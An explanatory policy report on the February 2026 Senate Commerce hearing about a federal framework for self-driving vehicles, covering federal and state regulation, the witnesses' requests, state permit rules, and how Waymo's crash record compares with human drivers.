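# The push for a federal autonomous vehicle framework at the February 2026 Senate Commerce hearing

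## Who regulates cars in the United States, and why Congress returned to self-driving in 2026

On 4 February 2026 the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation held a hearing on whether Congress should set national rules for self-driving vehicles, known as a federal framework. The United States had no such framework at the time, but it had a federal agency with general powers over vehicle safety and a growing body of state law. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, reports that 43 states had enacted legislation on automated vehicles by that month. The committee's chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wanted a framework that year, as did the witnesses from Tesla and from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor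 who also testified, warned against overriding the states. Much of their disagreement is about how to change the division of car regulation between Washington and the states, which dates from the 1960s.

### The federal half and the state half

Roughly, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates vehicles under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. NHTSA says it sets and enforces safety standards for new vehicles and manages recalls, while states license human drivers, register vehicles, make and enforce traffic laws, and conduct safety inspections if they choose. States also regulate insurance and liability. Smith's *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), written for three members of the committee after the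 hearing, explains that an injured person's right to sue a company generally comes from state law. A second federal agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), also oversees commercial trucks and buses in operation.

Preemption means that federal law displaces state or local law. The 1966 Act already preempts some state law. Where a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if it is identical to the federal one. The Act also has savings clauses, which leave particular state laws or lawsuits in place. Under one, a manufacturer can still be liable for an injury even if its vehicle met every federal standard.

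### How a car gets onto the road, and how NHTSA gets it off again

Dozens of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) cover how a vehicle avoids a crash, protects people during one and helps them survive afterward. They cover parts as specific as brake hoses and rearview mirrors. NHTSA estimates that the standards saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019.

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, a process called self-certification, and no federal official approves a new model before it goes on sale. NHTSA "manages" this process, according to Wisconsin DOT's public guide *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, but the manufacturer is responsible for compliance. NHTSA can later obtain vehicles or equipment and check whether they comply.

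A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, and for that NHTSA has its power over defects. Warnings reach the agency from owners, dealers, police and manufacturers. It decides whether to ask the company for information or to open an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months. If the agency finds that a vehicle breaks a standard, has a safety defect or poses an unreasonable risk, it can require a recall: the manufacturer must notify the owners and pay for a repair or a replacement. Many recalls start with the manufacturer and need no order. (A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, also investigates some crashes, but it can only make recommendations to NHTSA.)

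The defect power is important for self-driving because NHTSA can use it even where no federal standard applies, as the National Academies, the scientific advisory body, note in an account of the agency's automated vehicle policy. Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in December 2023 after NHTSA investigated its Autopilot system, and the robotaxi company Cruise, then part of General Motors, recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles in August 2024 to close a federal probe. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles over a software error in February 2024. Such a recall can consist of a software update sent over the air. But an investigation usually starts from a reported problem in vehicles already on the road, so companies, states and passengers learn little from it beforehand about how safe a driving system has to be.

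### What counts as self-driving

Regulators and companies classify driving automation on a six-level scale from SAE International, a standards body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. The scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere a person could). The 2026 debate concerns the middle levels, which differ mainly in what the human still has to do.

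- **Level 2.** The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must supervise it the whole time. A car that combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, is a typical case. So is the system that Tesla sells to car owners under the name Full Self-Driving. This is driver assistance.
- **Level 3.** The car drives itself in limited conditions and the human may stop supervising, but has to take over when the system reaches its limits. Honda began selling a car with such a system, for use in traffic jams, in 2021.
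- **Level 4.** The car needs no human driver at all, so long as it stays within the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its developer designed it. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain (ODD). Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix and Los Angeles are Level 4.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving at Levels 3, 4 and 5. The term autonomous vehicle (AV) covers only Levels 4 and 5, where no one expects a human to supervise, and nobody sells a Level 5 vehicle. Farrah (2026) draws the same line in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, the industry association's statement to the committee, and insists that driver assistance is not autonomous driving. A Level 3 car has an ADS but is not an AV, so a statute on vehicles with an ADS would cover Level 3 cars that a statute on AVs would miss.

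### When the vehicle is also the driver

The 1966 arrangement works because a car and its driver are separate, which is not true of an AV. For example, a state law requiring drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children off is ordinary traffic law, which belongs to the states. But if software is driving, whether the car stops depends on how a company designed the software, so a state that demands better stopping is arguably regulating vehicle performance, which is the federal government's responsibility. Driving tests and license suspensions raise the same problem.

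Officials saw the difficulty early. Government Technology's *DOT Lays Out Role for States in Regulating Self Driving Cars*, a news report on the Department of Transportation's first self-driving policy, describes how NHTSA had accepted that a car's software could be the "driver" for federal purposes and was now asking states to search their own codes for language that assumed a human. Wisconsin's guide still lists who licenses the automation as "undetermined", and adds that most states that allow self-driving cars require a permit before testing. Smith instead considers the driver to be the company that develops and deploys the vehicle, acting through its software and the remote staff who guide the vehicle when it needs help. If that is right, the states' existing authority over drivers extends fairly naturally to companies, but if the software is just another vehicle component, most of the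 authority belongs to the federal government. The 1966 Act, which Congress wrote with human drivers in mind, gives some support to both readings.

Federal regulation also has gaps. Many of the FMVSS were written for vehicles with a human driver, a steering wheel and pedals, so a manufacturer that wants to leave these controls out of an AV may have to ask NHTSA for an exemption. NHTSA has also been slow to write new rules. By March 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted eleven rulemakings on automated vehicles since 2018, of which the agency had finished one. That rule, from 2022, covers how vehicles with an ADS protect their occupants in a crash, but not how well the system drives. NHTSA asked for comments in 2020 on a framework for judging driving performance, and more than five years later was still analyzing the replies. There was therefore no federal standard for driving performance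 that a state law could conflict with, and the states kept legislating.

### The bills of 2017 and 2018

Congress had come close to passing a self-driving law once before. In 2017 the House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously approved H.R. 3388, the SELF DRIVE Act, and on 6 September the full House passed it by voice vote, under a procedure it generally reserves for uncontroversial bills. Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee had agreed in June on principles for their own bill, which became S. 1885, the AV START Act. The committee sent it to the full Senate in November.

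*Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* (Canis, 2021), another Congressional Research Service report, describes what the two bills had in common. Both would have stopped states from regulating much of the design and performance of automated vehicles while leaving them most of their powers over drivers. Both would also have raised the number of vehicles not meeting the FMVSS that each manufacturer could put on the road each year. The limit would have risen in steps from 2,500 to 100,000 under the House bill and 80,000 under the Senate's. In return, companies would have had to report to the government on how they were addressing safety, but neither bill required NHTSA to set up a protocol for assessing those reports.

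The Senate never voted on the bill. On 14 March 2018 five Democratic senators, among them Edward Markey of Massachusetts, wrote to its sponsors that its provisions on preemption, exemptions and cybersecurity might not do enough for safety. Four days later an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board later blamed an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber and deficiencies in both state and federal regulation. That December the committee's staff tried to rescue the bill with a draft that made several concessions. The draft made clear that states would keep their traffic laws and that people could still sue under state law, and it would have limited arbitration in cases of death or injury until new federal standards took effect. Congress adjourned without acting on it.

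Objections to the bill predated the Arizona crash, as the letter shows, so the crash alone does not explain its failure. The concessions in the December draft also suggest that the bill failed over its terms, chiefly what the states would lose and what the public would get in exchange. House members introduced new versions of the SELF DRIVE Act in the following two Congresses, and none became law.

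### Why 2026

The vehicles had changed by 2026. In April 2021, Canis wrote that widespread use of fully autonomous vehicles was probably many years off, and that the cars on sale were at Levels 1 and 2. Five years later, companies were running driverless taxis in several large cities. By Farrah's count, members of the industry association had driven more than 145 million autonomous miles on US public roads by May 2025.

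The legislative calendar mattered at least as much. Every few years Congress passes a surface transportation reauthorization, a multi-year law that authorizes spending on federal highway and transit programs, road safety, research and, since 2015, passenger rail. Maman (2026) counts nine since 1978 in *Congressional Votes on Surface Transportation Authorizations, 1978-2021*. The latest, part of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

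A surface transportation reauthorization is a good bill to attach other measures to because Congress can't comfortably let the law lapse. APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), a bulletin from the public transit association, notes that surface transportation programs would have shut down on 1 October without at least a stopgap. Every state wants the highway money, and the final votes are often lopsided, as in 2005 (412 to 8 in the House) and 2015 (83 to 16 in the Senate). AV START never got floor time, which a reauthorization is sure to get eventually. Reauthorizations already deal with road safety, and earlier ones have included vehicle measures. The 2015 law included the Driver Privacy Act, under which the data in a car's crash recorder belong to the owner, and ordered a review of federal policy on automated vehicles. The 2021 law ordered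 research on systems that monitor whether a driver is paying attention. These additions were modest compared with a national framework that would limit what states can do.

The highway reauthorization is also usually late, so any measure attached to it has to wait. Maman's figures show that all five reauthorizations that expired between 1997 and 2020 needed extensions, and that the 2005 law needed ten, which kept it in force for another 33 months. Several Senate committees share the work of writing the bill. In June 2026 the leaders of one of them gave that as a reason for the Senate's slow progress, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026).

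### The hearing

The House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing in mid-January 2026 on draft vehicle safety bills, some of them about AVs. The full Senate Commerce Committee followed on Wednesday 4 February with a hearing titled "Hit the Road, Mac: The Future of Self-Driving Cars", where it took testimony but did not vote on a bill. Cruz presided, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member (the committee's senior Democrat), spoke after him. *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, an account by the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, reports that both favored a strong federal role, but that Cruz wanted AV provisions in the reauthorization and Cantwell did not think it was the right bill for them. Gary Peters of Michigan, who had sponsored AV START, and Markey, who had signed the letter against it, also asked questions.

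The Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), its official page for the hearing, lists four witnesses:

- Lars Moravy, vice president of vehicle engineering at Tesla
- Mauricio Peña, chief safety officer at Waymo
- Jeff Farrah, chief executive of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association
- Bryant Walker Smith, associate professor of law at the University of South Carolina

Three of the four witnesses spoke for the industry, and Smith was the only one from outside it. One of the three represented Waymo, which belongs to Farrah's association, as do Uber, Ford, General Motors and the trucking company Aurora. Tesla is not on the association's list of members. No one testified for NHTSA, a state regulator or crash victims. The next day, House members introduced H.R. 7390, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026.

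## What Cruz and Waymo asked for, and the differing state laws they complained of

"Federal framework" has no fixed legal meaning. The people who asked for one at the hearing wanted it to include different things, and they were vague about how much state law it would displace. Cruz and the companies all argued that a framework was needed because the states had produced a "patchwork" of rules that makes it hard for companies to grow. Their requests would mostly not fix that problem.

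### Cruz's case for a national standard

In his opening statement, published in full in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*, Cruz said that AVs were already on the road and that Congress's failure to set clear rules for them was "no longer neutral" but unsafe. Without federal oversight, he said, the country risked a "fragmented patchwork of state laws" that would harm safety, innovation and competitiveness. He praised Texas, where driverless trucks and taxis were already operating, and complained that some states "seemingly wish to put up metaphorical roadblocks", though he named none. He called the reauthorization "the moment for Congress to act" and wanted a framework that would provide "uniform safety standards, liability clarity, and consumer confidence" without obliging anyone to buy an AV.

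Cruz did not explain what the standards would measure, who would be liable for what, or which state laws would be overridden. Most of his statement is about the benefits he expects from AVs, chiefly fewer road deaths and a lead over China. He also attacked opponents of a national standard, including "some insurance interests", whose high premiums he said depend on preventable crashes. Even if he is right about their motive, their objections could still be sound.

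He was more favorable toward insurers that, in his view, follow the data, such as Lemonade, which charges less for cars in "full self-driving mode". But *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (Moravy, 2026), the Tesla executive's written statement, makes clear that the discount of about 50% per mile is based on data from the supervised version of Full Self-Driving. That version is a driver-assistance system, so the discount is weak evidence about AVs.

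### What the witnesses asked for

The companies were more specific. Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, listed four legislative priorities for Waymo:

- a requirement that manufacturers document a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment
- a national repository of safety data, such as crashes and miles traveled, that state regulators and the public could consult
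- changes to the FMVSS so that vehicles designed only for autonomous use would not need steering wheels and pedals
- the AV Accessibility Act, a separate bill on passengers with disabilities

Moravy gave no such list. He asked Congress to authorize the Department of Transportation to write national standards for autonomy, and to update federal rules that predate electric drivetrains, automated driving and over-the-air software updates. He cited the Federal Aviation Administration as a model, crediting it with helping Americans lead the world in aircraft. That comparison would support more regulation than Tesla requested, because the aviation agency certifies an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers, whereas carmakers certify their own vehicles. Moravy did not ask Congress to end self-certification.

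Farrah explicitly asked to keep self-certification and NHTSA's powers over defects and recalls. His association's list, by far the longest, includes all four of Waymo's items and several more. One addition would let developers carry paying passengers and freight while testing vehicles that do not meet the FMVSS. Current law lets only certain established manufacturers test such vehicles on public roads without an exemption. Another would clarify that a company may lock or alter a car's manual controls while the car drives itself, which an existing ban on disabling safety equipment might otherwise prevent. He also wanted a voluntary national demonstration program, mandatory cybersecurity and privacy plans, and new rules for driverless trucks.

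| Request | Cruz | Peña (Waymo) | Moravy (Tesla) | Farrah (industry association) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National safety standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case requirement | Not named | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| National safety data repository | Not named | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| FMVSS without manual controls | Not named | Yes | General modernization only | Yes |
| AV Accessibility Act | Not named | Yes | Not named | Yes |
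| Clearer liability | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Rules for driverless trucks | Not named | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Enactment in the reauthorization | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |

*Requests in Cruz's opening statement and the witnesses' written testimony.*

Only Cruz asked for clearer liability, and nobody requested preemption by name. Peña warned that a "fragmented landscape of state regulations" creates uncertainty, slows investment and gives people unequal access to the technology, but nothing on his list would by itself stop a state from requiring a permit. Farrah wrote of a federal policy that "complements" the work of the states. When Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri asked about room for local differences, Farrah replied that states and localities would still have a role, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

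The industry did want preemption. Farrah also wrote that only the federal government can make uniform rules on vehicle design, construction and performance. He told the committee that the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would limit state rules on automated driving systems, already included many of his association's priorities. Two of his own requests would bind the states directly: the AV Accessibility Act and a provision expressly allowing driverless trucks to operate in interstate commerce with no human on board.

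### The AV Accessibility Act and the coalition for a framework

A state could in principle treat the passenger in a driverless taxi as its operator and require the passenger to have a driver's license. This would exclude blind people, who perhaps have the most to gain from the technology. As Farrah describes it, the AV Accessibility Act (H.R. 4419) would bar states from issuing licenses in a way that stops people with disabilities, or anyone else without a driver's license, from riding in a vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS). The bill also orders a study of how streets and other infrastructure could make it easier for disabled people to find and board a driverless taxi.

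The National Federation of the Blind's *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* (2026), sent two days before the hearing, calls the license provision "essential" and asks for it as part of a national framework. The provision's effect would vary by state. It would change little in Texas, where an AV driving itself already needs neither a licensed human driver nor a license under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025).

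Wheelchair users face a different obstacle, which neither part of the bill would remove. When Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois raised it at the hearing, Peña said that Waymo offers wheelchair-accessible rides, but not fully autonomous ones, and could not say when that would change. Farrah's association separately asked for federal money to test a standard docking system that would let wheelchair users secure their chairs automatically.

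The National Federation of the Blind belongs to United for Autonomy, a coalition formed in November 2025 to campaign for a federal framework. The day before the hearing, United for Autonomy (2026) sent the committee its own letter. The roughly two dozen signatories include the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Trucking Associations, the main trade group for carmakers, four organizations of blind or disabled people and two truck safety groups. They want legislation that promotes safety, accessibility, supply chains and cybersecurity. They note that the states have "set the pace" so far, and they do not ask Congress to override them. The coalition is therefore good evidence of support for some federal law, but not of support for preemption.

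### How much the state laws differ

The patchwork argument works only if state laws differ, the differences are costly, the costs slow deployment, and a federal law could remove them.

State laws differ but have a common core. Farrah counts 26 states with AV deployment statutes. Many of these laws authorize Level 4 or 5 vehicles, require them to obey traffic law, set up arrangements with police and emergency crews, and deal with insurance. He commended the states for passing them and hoped that more would. The Congressional Research Service's count is higher, at 43 states, because it includes legislation on automated vehicles of any kind. A state outside the 26 may simply have no law that says AVs are allowed, rather than a ban on them.

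The larger differences among California, Texas and Nevada are in what a company must do before it carries passengers and what the state can do when something goes wrong.

**California** requires companies to test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to deploy, under rules that took effect in part on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) puts the requirement for ordinary cars at 50,000 miles of testing in each phase, plus a safety case. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and order their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request. From July, police officers who see an AV commit a traffic violation could issue a formal notice, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's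 *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California Public Utilities Commission must also approve passenger service.

Few companies complete this process. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, six that have received permits to test without one, and three that have received permits to deploy without one. Cruise lost its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023. At the time, the California DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. Under the 2026 rules, it can also restrict a company's fleet size, hours, area or types of road.

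**Texas** asks for written assurances. S.B. 2807 created the state's first authorization requirement for commercial AVs, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* gives 28 May 2026 as the date from which the state could enforce it. When Cruz praised his state's clear rules in February, then, a company did not yet need an authorization to run a driverless taxi there. An applicant has to acknowledge in writing that its vehicles:

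- can obey traffic law
- have a recording device
- have an ADS that complies with federal law
- can come to a safe stop if the system fails
- have registration and title
- have insurance

It must also give the state police department a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. Texas requires no test miles and no safety case, charges no fee and sets no expiry date. Under the Texas Legislature's text, the department "shall approve" an application that meets these requirements, and cities may not regulate the operation of AVs.

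Texas also has less power than California over companies that are already operating. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced in June that the public can now file safety complaints. But the department can restrict or suspend an authorization on safety grounds only if a vehicle's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to, and it must first give the company a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company asks for a hearing and the state does not hold it in time, the authorization automatically comes back into force.

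**Nevada** licenses each company's service and limits its size. On 20 August 2026 the state's transportation authority approved three companies to carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), Tesla may operate up to 5,000 vehicles in the first 12 months of its permit, and Waymo and Aviari may operate up to 1,000 each. The approved area includes the Las Vegas airport, but companies also need permission from the county's aviation department to serve it.

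A state can also ban a type of vehicle altogether, which is a much bigger difference than any of these. Until April 2026, California banned AVs of more than about 10,000 pounds, which kept out heavy trucks.

The Senate Commerce Committee calls the state rules "inconsistent and often conflicting". "Inconsistent" is fair, but "conflicting" is harder to support, at least for the main permit rules in these three states, because a robotaxi company can obey all of them at once. A company that has met California's testing requirements has done far more than Texas requires, and the Texas rules don't prevent that. The states differ in how much work they require and how soon they can step in.

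### Waymo under all three sets of rules

In February 2026 Waymo served six metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. By mid-November it had 13 operating areas according to the CNN report *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), or 15 according to the car site Motor1. Waymo had roughly doubled its territory in nine months without a federal framework.

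On August 4, Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone, as it announced in *From the road* (2026), after carrying nearly 150,000 people from a waiting list since February. In the middle of the month, California's utilities commission let it expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and start service in Sacramento and San Diego, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*. Nevada approved its Las Vegas service on August 20. Waymo made these advances under staged permits, written assurances and a fleet cap.

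A Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane in March, and another drove into flood water in San Antonio in April, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Both incidents happened before Texas could enforce its authorization rules.

On 11 November that year, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV had found "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only in California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) describes the halt as temporary.

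Supporters of a national framework could reasonably object that the California DMV had in effect changed Waymo's service in Arizona, Florida and Texas, whose residents have no say over the agency. But Waymo stopped voluntarily outside California, and it had good reason to, because a fault in its driving software is likely to matter wherever the software is used. A single national regulator would have faced the same construction-zone problem, and a national order would have hurt Waymo at least as much. The ban was also narrower than the suspension or revocation that the DMV would have had to use under its old rules, since it did not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets.

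### Whether the differences are costly, and whether they slow anyone down

In written testimony, none of the industry witnesses put a figure on the cost of the patchwork of state laws. When Cruz asked about its risks, Moravy said it produced a lot of uncertainty, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that he called for a path consistent across all 50 states. His written statement objects to outdated federal rules but does not complain about state law.

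The most concrete complaint came from Peña, who wanted the national repository partly to standardize a "state-by-state patchwork" of data reporting requirements. California's new rules partly address this by accepting crash reports in the federal format, which the state would keep even if the federal government stopped collecting such reports. But the rules also call for reports on system failures, total mileage and vehicles stuck in traffic, and on hard braking during tests. A company that operates in several states may well have to keep several sets of records.

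California requires 50,000 test miles for each testing phase. The California Assembly Transportation Committee reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 60,000 miles a day. At that pace, Waymo covers the miles for one phase in less than a day. A new company with ten test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 50 days for each phase and would have to write its safety case with a much smaller staff. Rules like these probably burden a newcomer more, relative to its size, than they burden Waymo. Delay can also be expensive. California took 20 months to finalize its draft rules, and the truck developers had to wait the whole time.

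It is harder to establish whether such costs slow deployment. Waymo's growth in 2026 shows that a well-funded company can expand quickly under varied state rules, but it might have grown faster under uniform ones. Some of the delay comes from Waymo's own procedures. According to Peña, a board of three senior executives has to approve every software update, fleet increase and new territory, and Waymo first tests in each new place with people behind the wheel. It would presumably do this under any law. Peña also warned that fragmented rules were slowing investment, a few days after Waymo announced $16 billion in new funding. Smaller companies may find it harder to raise money, but the hearing produced no evidence about them.

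California's strict rules have not kept AVs out of the state, where Waymo was providing more than a million trips a month by September 2025. Companies have reported 1,352 AV crashes in California to NHTSA, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. The California Assembly Transportation Committee takes these figures as a sign that AVs operate mainly in those three states. Waymo's engineers are in Silicon Valley, so the company would probably have started nearby whatever the rules were.

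An outright ban keeps a vehicle off the road however safe it is and however much its developer would spend on permits. California, for example, did not allow driverless heavy trucks to operate before April 2026. Peña's point about unequal access is also strongest against bans, because people in a state that keeps driverless taxis out cannot ride in one there at any price. Cruz and the companies weakened their patchwork argument by not saying which states they meant.

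### Whether a federal law would remove the differences

If Congress passed only the four items on Waymo's list, without otherwise limiting state powers, most of the differing state rules would remain. California could still require its own safety case and test miles, and Nevada could still cap Waymo's fleet at 1,000. The national repository would save companies work only if states accepted its data in place of their own reports. Changing the FMVSS would remove a federal obstacle. Only the AV Accessibility Act would directly override a state rule, and that rule is fairly narrow.

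Congress would have to preempt state laws to remove the differences between them, but doing so might replace one kind of uncertainty with another. Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, predicts that preemption could bring years of litigation over what states may still do. He has read many versions of preemption language over the years and found the effect of each unclear. Some differences would remain if states and localities keep a role, as Farrah expects.

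Smith also disputes that variety in state laws is bad for companies. In his view, it gives them a choice of rules. Some have embraced California for the certainty they think it offers and others Texas for its flexibility, he told the committee, and Waymo has done both. Waymo's expansion in the months after the hearing fits his description.

The industry responds that companies need national rules even if they can choose which states to operate in. Farrah called state deployment laws helpful but "inherently limited", because states cannot set uniform rules for the design, construction and performance of vehicles. Cruz likewise said that AVs "can't just stop at Texas' border".

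How much a company needs uniform rules depends on the vehicle. A robotaxi works within one metropolitan area, so its operator can choose its cities and apply for one permit at a time. A long-distance truck may cross several states in a day, and the strictest state's rules can block the whole route. A privately owned AV would go wherever its owner wanted, and its maker could not reasonably expect the owner to check permit rules at each state line. Texas already exempts individually owned AVs in personal use from its authorization requirement, but other states need not do the same. The need for uniform rules is therefore greatest for trucking companies and for carmakers like Tesla that sell to the public. It is weakest for Waymo, although Waymo complained about state rules in its written testimony and Tesla did not.

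## Road deaths and competition with China as reasons to act

Cruz and the industry witnesses argued that Congress should act soon because people are dying on American roads and Chinese companies are competing for the world AV market. The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing notice, *Chairman Cruz Announces February 4th Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), includes both reasons. Some of the evidence behind them is strong. The weakest part of both arguments is the assumption that a federal statute would reduce road deaths and help American companies compete.

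### The safety argument and the 94% figure

The safety argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human error causes most crashes.
2. AVs crash less often than human drivers do.
3. National rules would spread AVs faster.
4. So delay costs lives.

According to the committee's notice, about 94% of all traffic crashes "are attributed to human error". The number comes from a two-page fact sheet, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). Between July 2005 and December 2007, researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, a sample representing about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash, they normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the surroundings,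 such as a slick road, in another 2%. The rest were unknown.

The fact sheet warns against interpreting the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. It is often just the last failure in a chain. Suppose a driver takes a badly marked bend too fast on worn tires and skids off the road. A researcher who records "too fast for the curve" attributes the critical reason to the driver, and the statistic leaves out the road markings and the tires. The researchers also inspected vehicles mostly from the outside, so they could easily have missed mechanical faults.

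Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticizes officials for often omitting the warning. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2013) traced an earlier figure of 93%, which NHTSA officials often quoted, to the same survey, but found that the survey's 2008 report did not contain it. Other studies did produce similar figures. A British study from 1980 found error or impairment to be the main factor in 95% of crashes, and an American study from 2001 found that driver behavior caused or contributed to 99%.

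We can't infer from that how many crashes would disappear if software did the driving. Of the crashes researchers attributed to drivers, 41% involved a failure to notice something and 33% a bad decision, such as misjudging a gap or another driver's speed. Only 7% involved sleep and similar lapses. Software doesn't fall asleep, but it can fail to notice a hazard or misjudge what another driver is about to do. An AV also replaces only one of the drivers in a two-car crash.

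### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Counting AV crashes is a better test of the safety argument. Waymo publishes its count on a regularly updated page, and the latest version covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, by the miles its cars drove. For the human benchmark, it divides police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, by the miles people drove there. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since dense neighborhoods have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them go unreported to police.

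Waymo's record counts Waymo vehicles that crashed, so a fair benchmark must also count human-driven vehicles that crashed, rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Counting human drivers' crashes instead would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
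|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

*Vehicles in crashes per million miles, all five areas, through June 2026, from Waymo's figures.*

Over the whole distance, Waymo had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected for average drivers. It had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark and 86% fewer with cyclists. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was smallest in rear-end crashes. It had 88 of these with injuries, against an expected 169, and they made up almost half of its injury crashes.

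As an example, Farrah wrote in his testimony that human drivers in San Francisco have 8.04 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets, while Waymo had 0.87 over 29.88 million miles between March 2022 and June 2025. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 240 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 26, a reduction of 89%. His association valued the difference at $71 million, or roughly $330,000 for each crash avoided.

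The San Francisco result has held up after another year of driving. Waymo's newest figures are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo, a reduction of 90%. Over 82.4 million miles, that is about 553 expected crashes and 55 observed. The human rate is lower than Farrah's, probably because Waymo now drives more outside the densest parts of the city. San Francisco is Waymo's best case, though. The reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles, where human drivers crash much less often.

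### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo is evaluating its own safety, which is a reason for caution, but its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and it publishes the data an outsider would need to repeat the calculation. It is more useful to ask whether any of its choices in the analysis could produce a gap this large.

The adjustment for unreported crashes does not explain most of Waymo's reduction. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. Robotaxis driving to a pickup have nobody inside to hurt, but this probably doesn't explain most of the reduction either, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag figures show a similar reduction. The average human driver may also be a low bar, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with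 Waymo, partly addressed this by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

The comparison has other gaps that are harder to fill. The benchmark does not account for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo had trouble with construction zones in 2026. Crash rates leave out failures that injure nobody, such as Waymo's mistakes around school buses and emergency scenes.

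Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. But the safety argument is about AVs in general, and a federal statute would cover every company that builds them. Waymo's record is little evidence of how safe a competitor with different sensors, software and attitude to risk would be. Smith told the committee that an AV is only as safe as the companies responsible for it.

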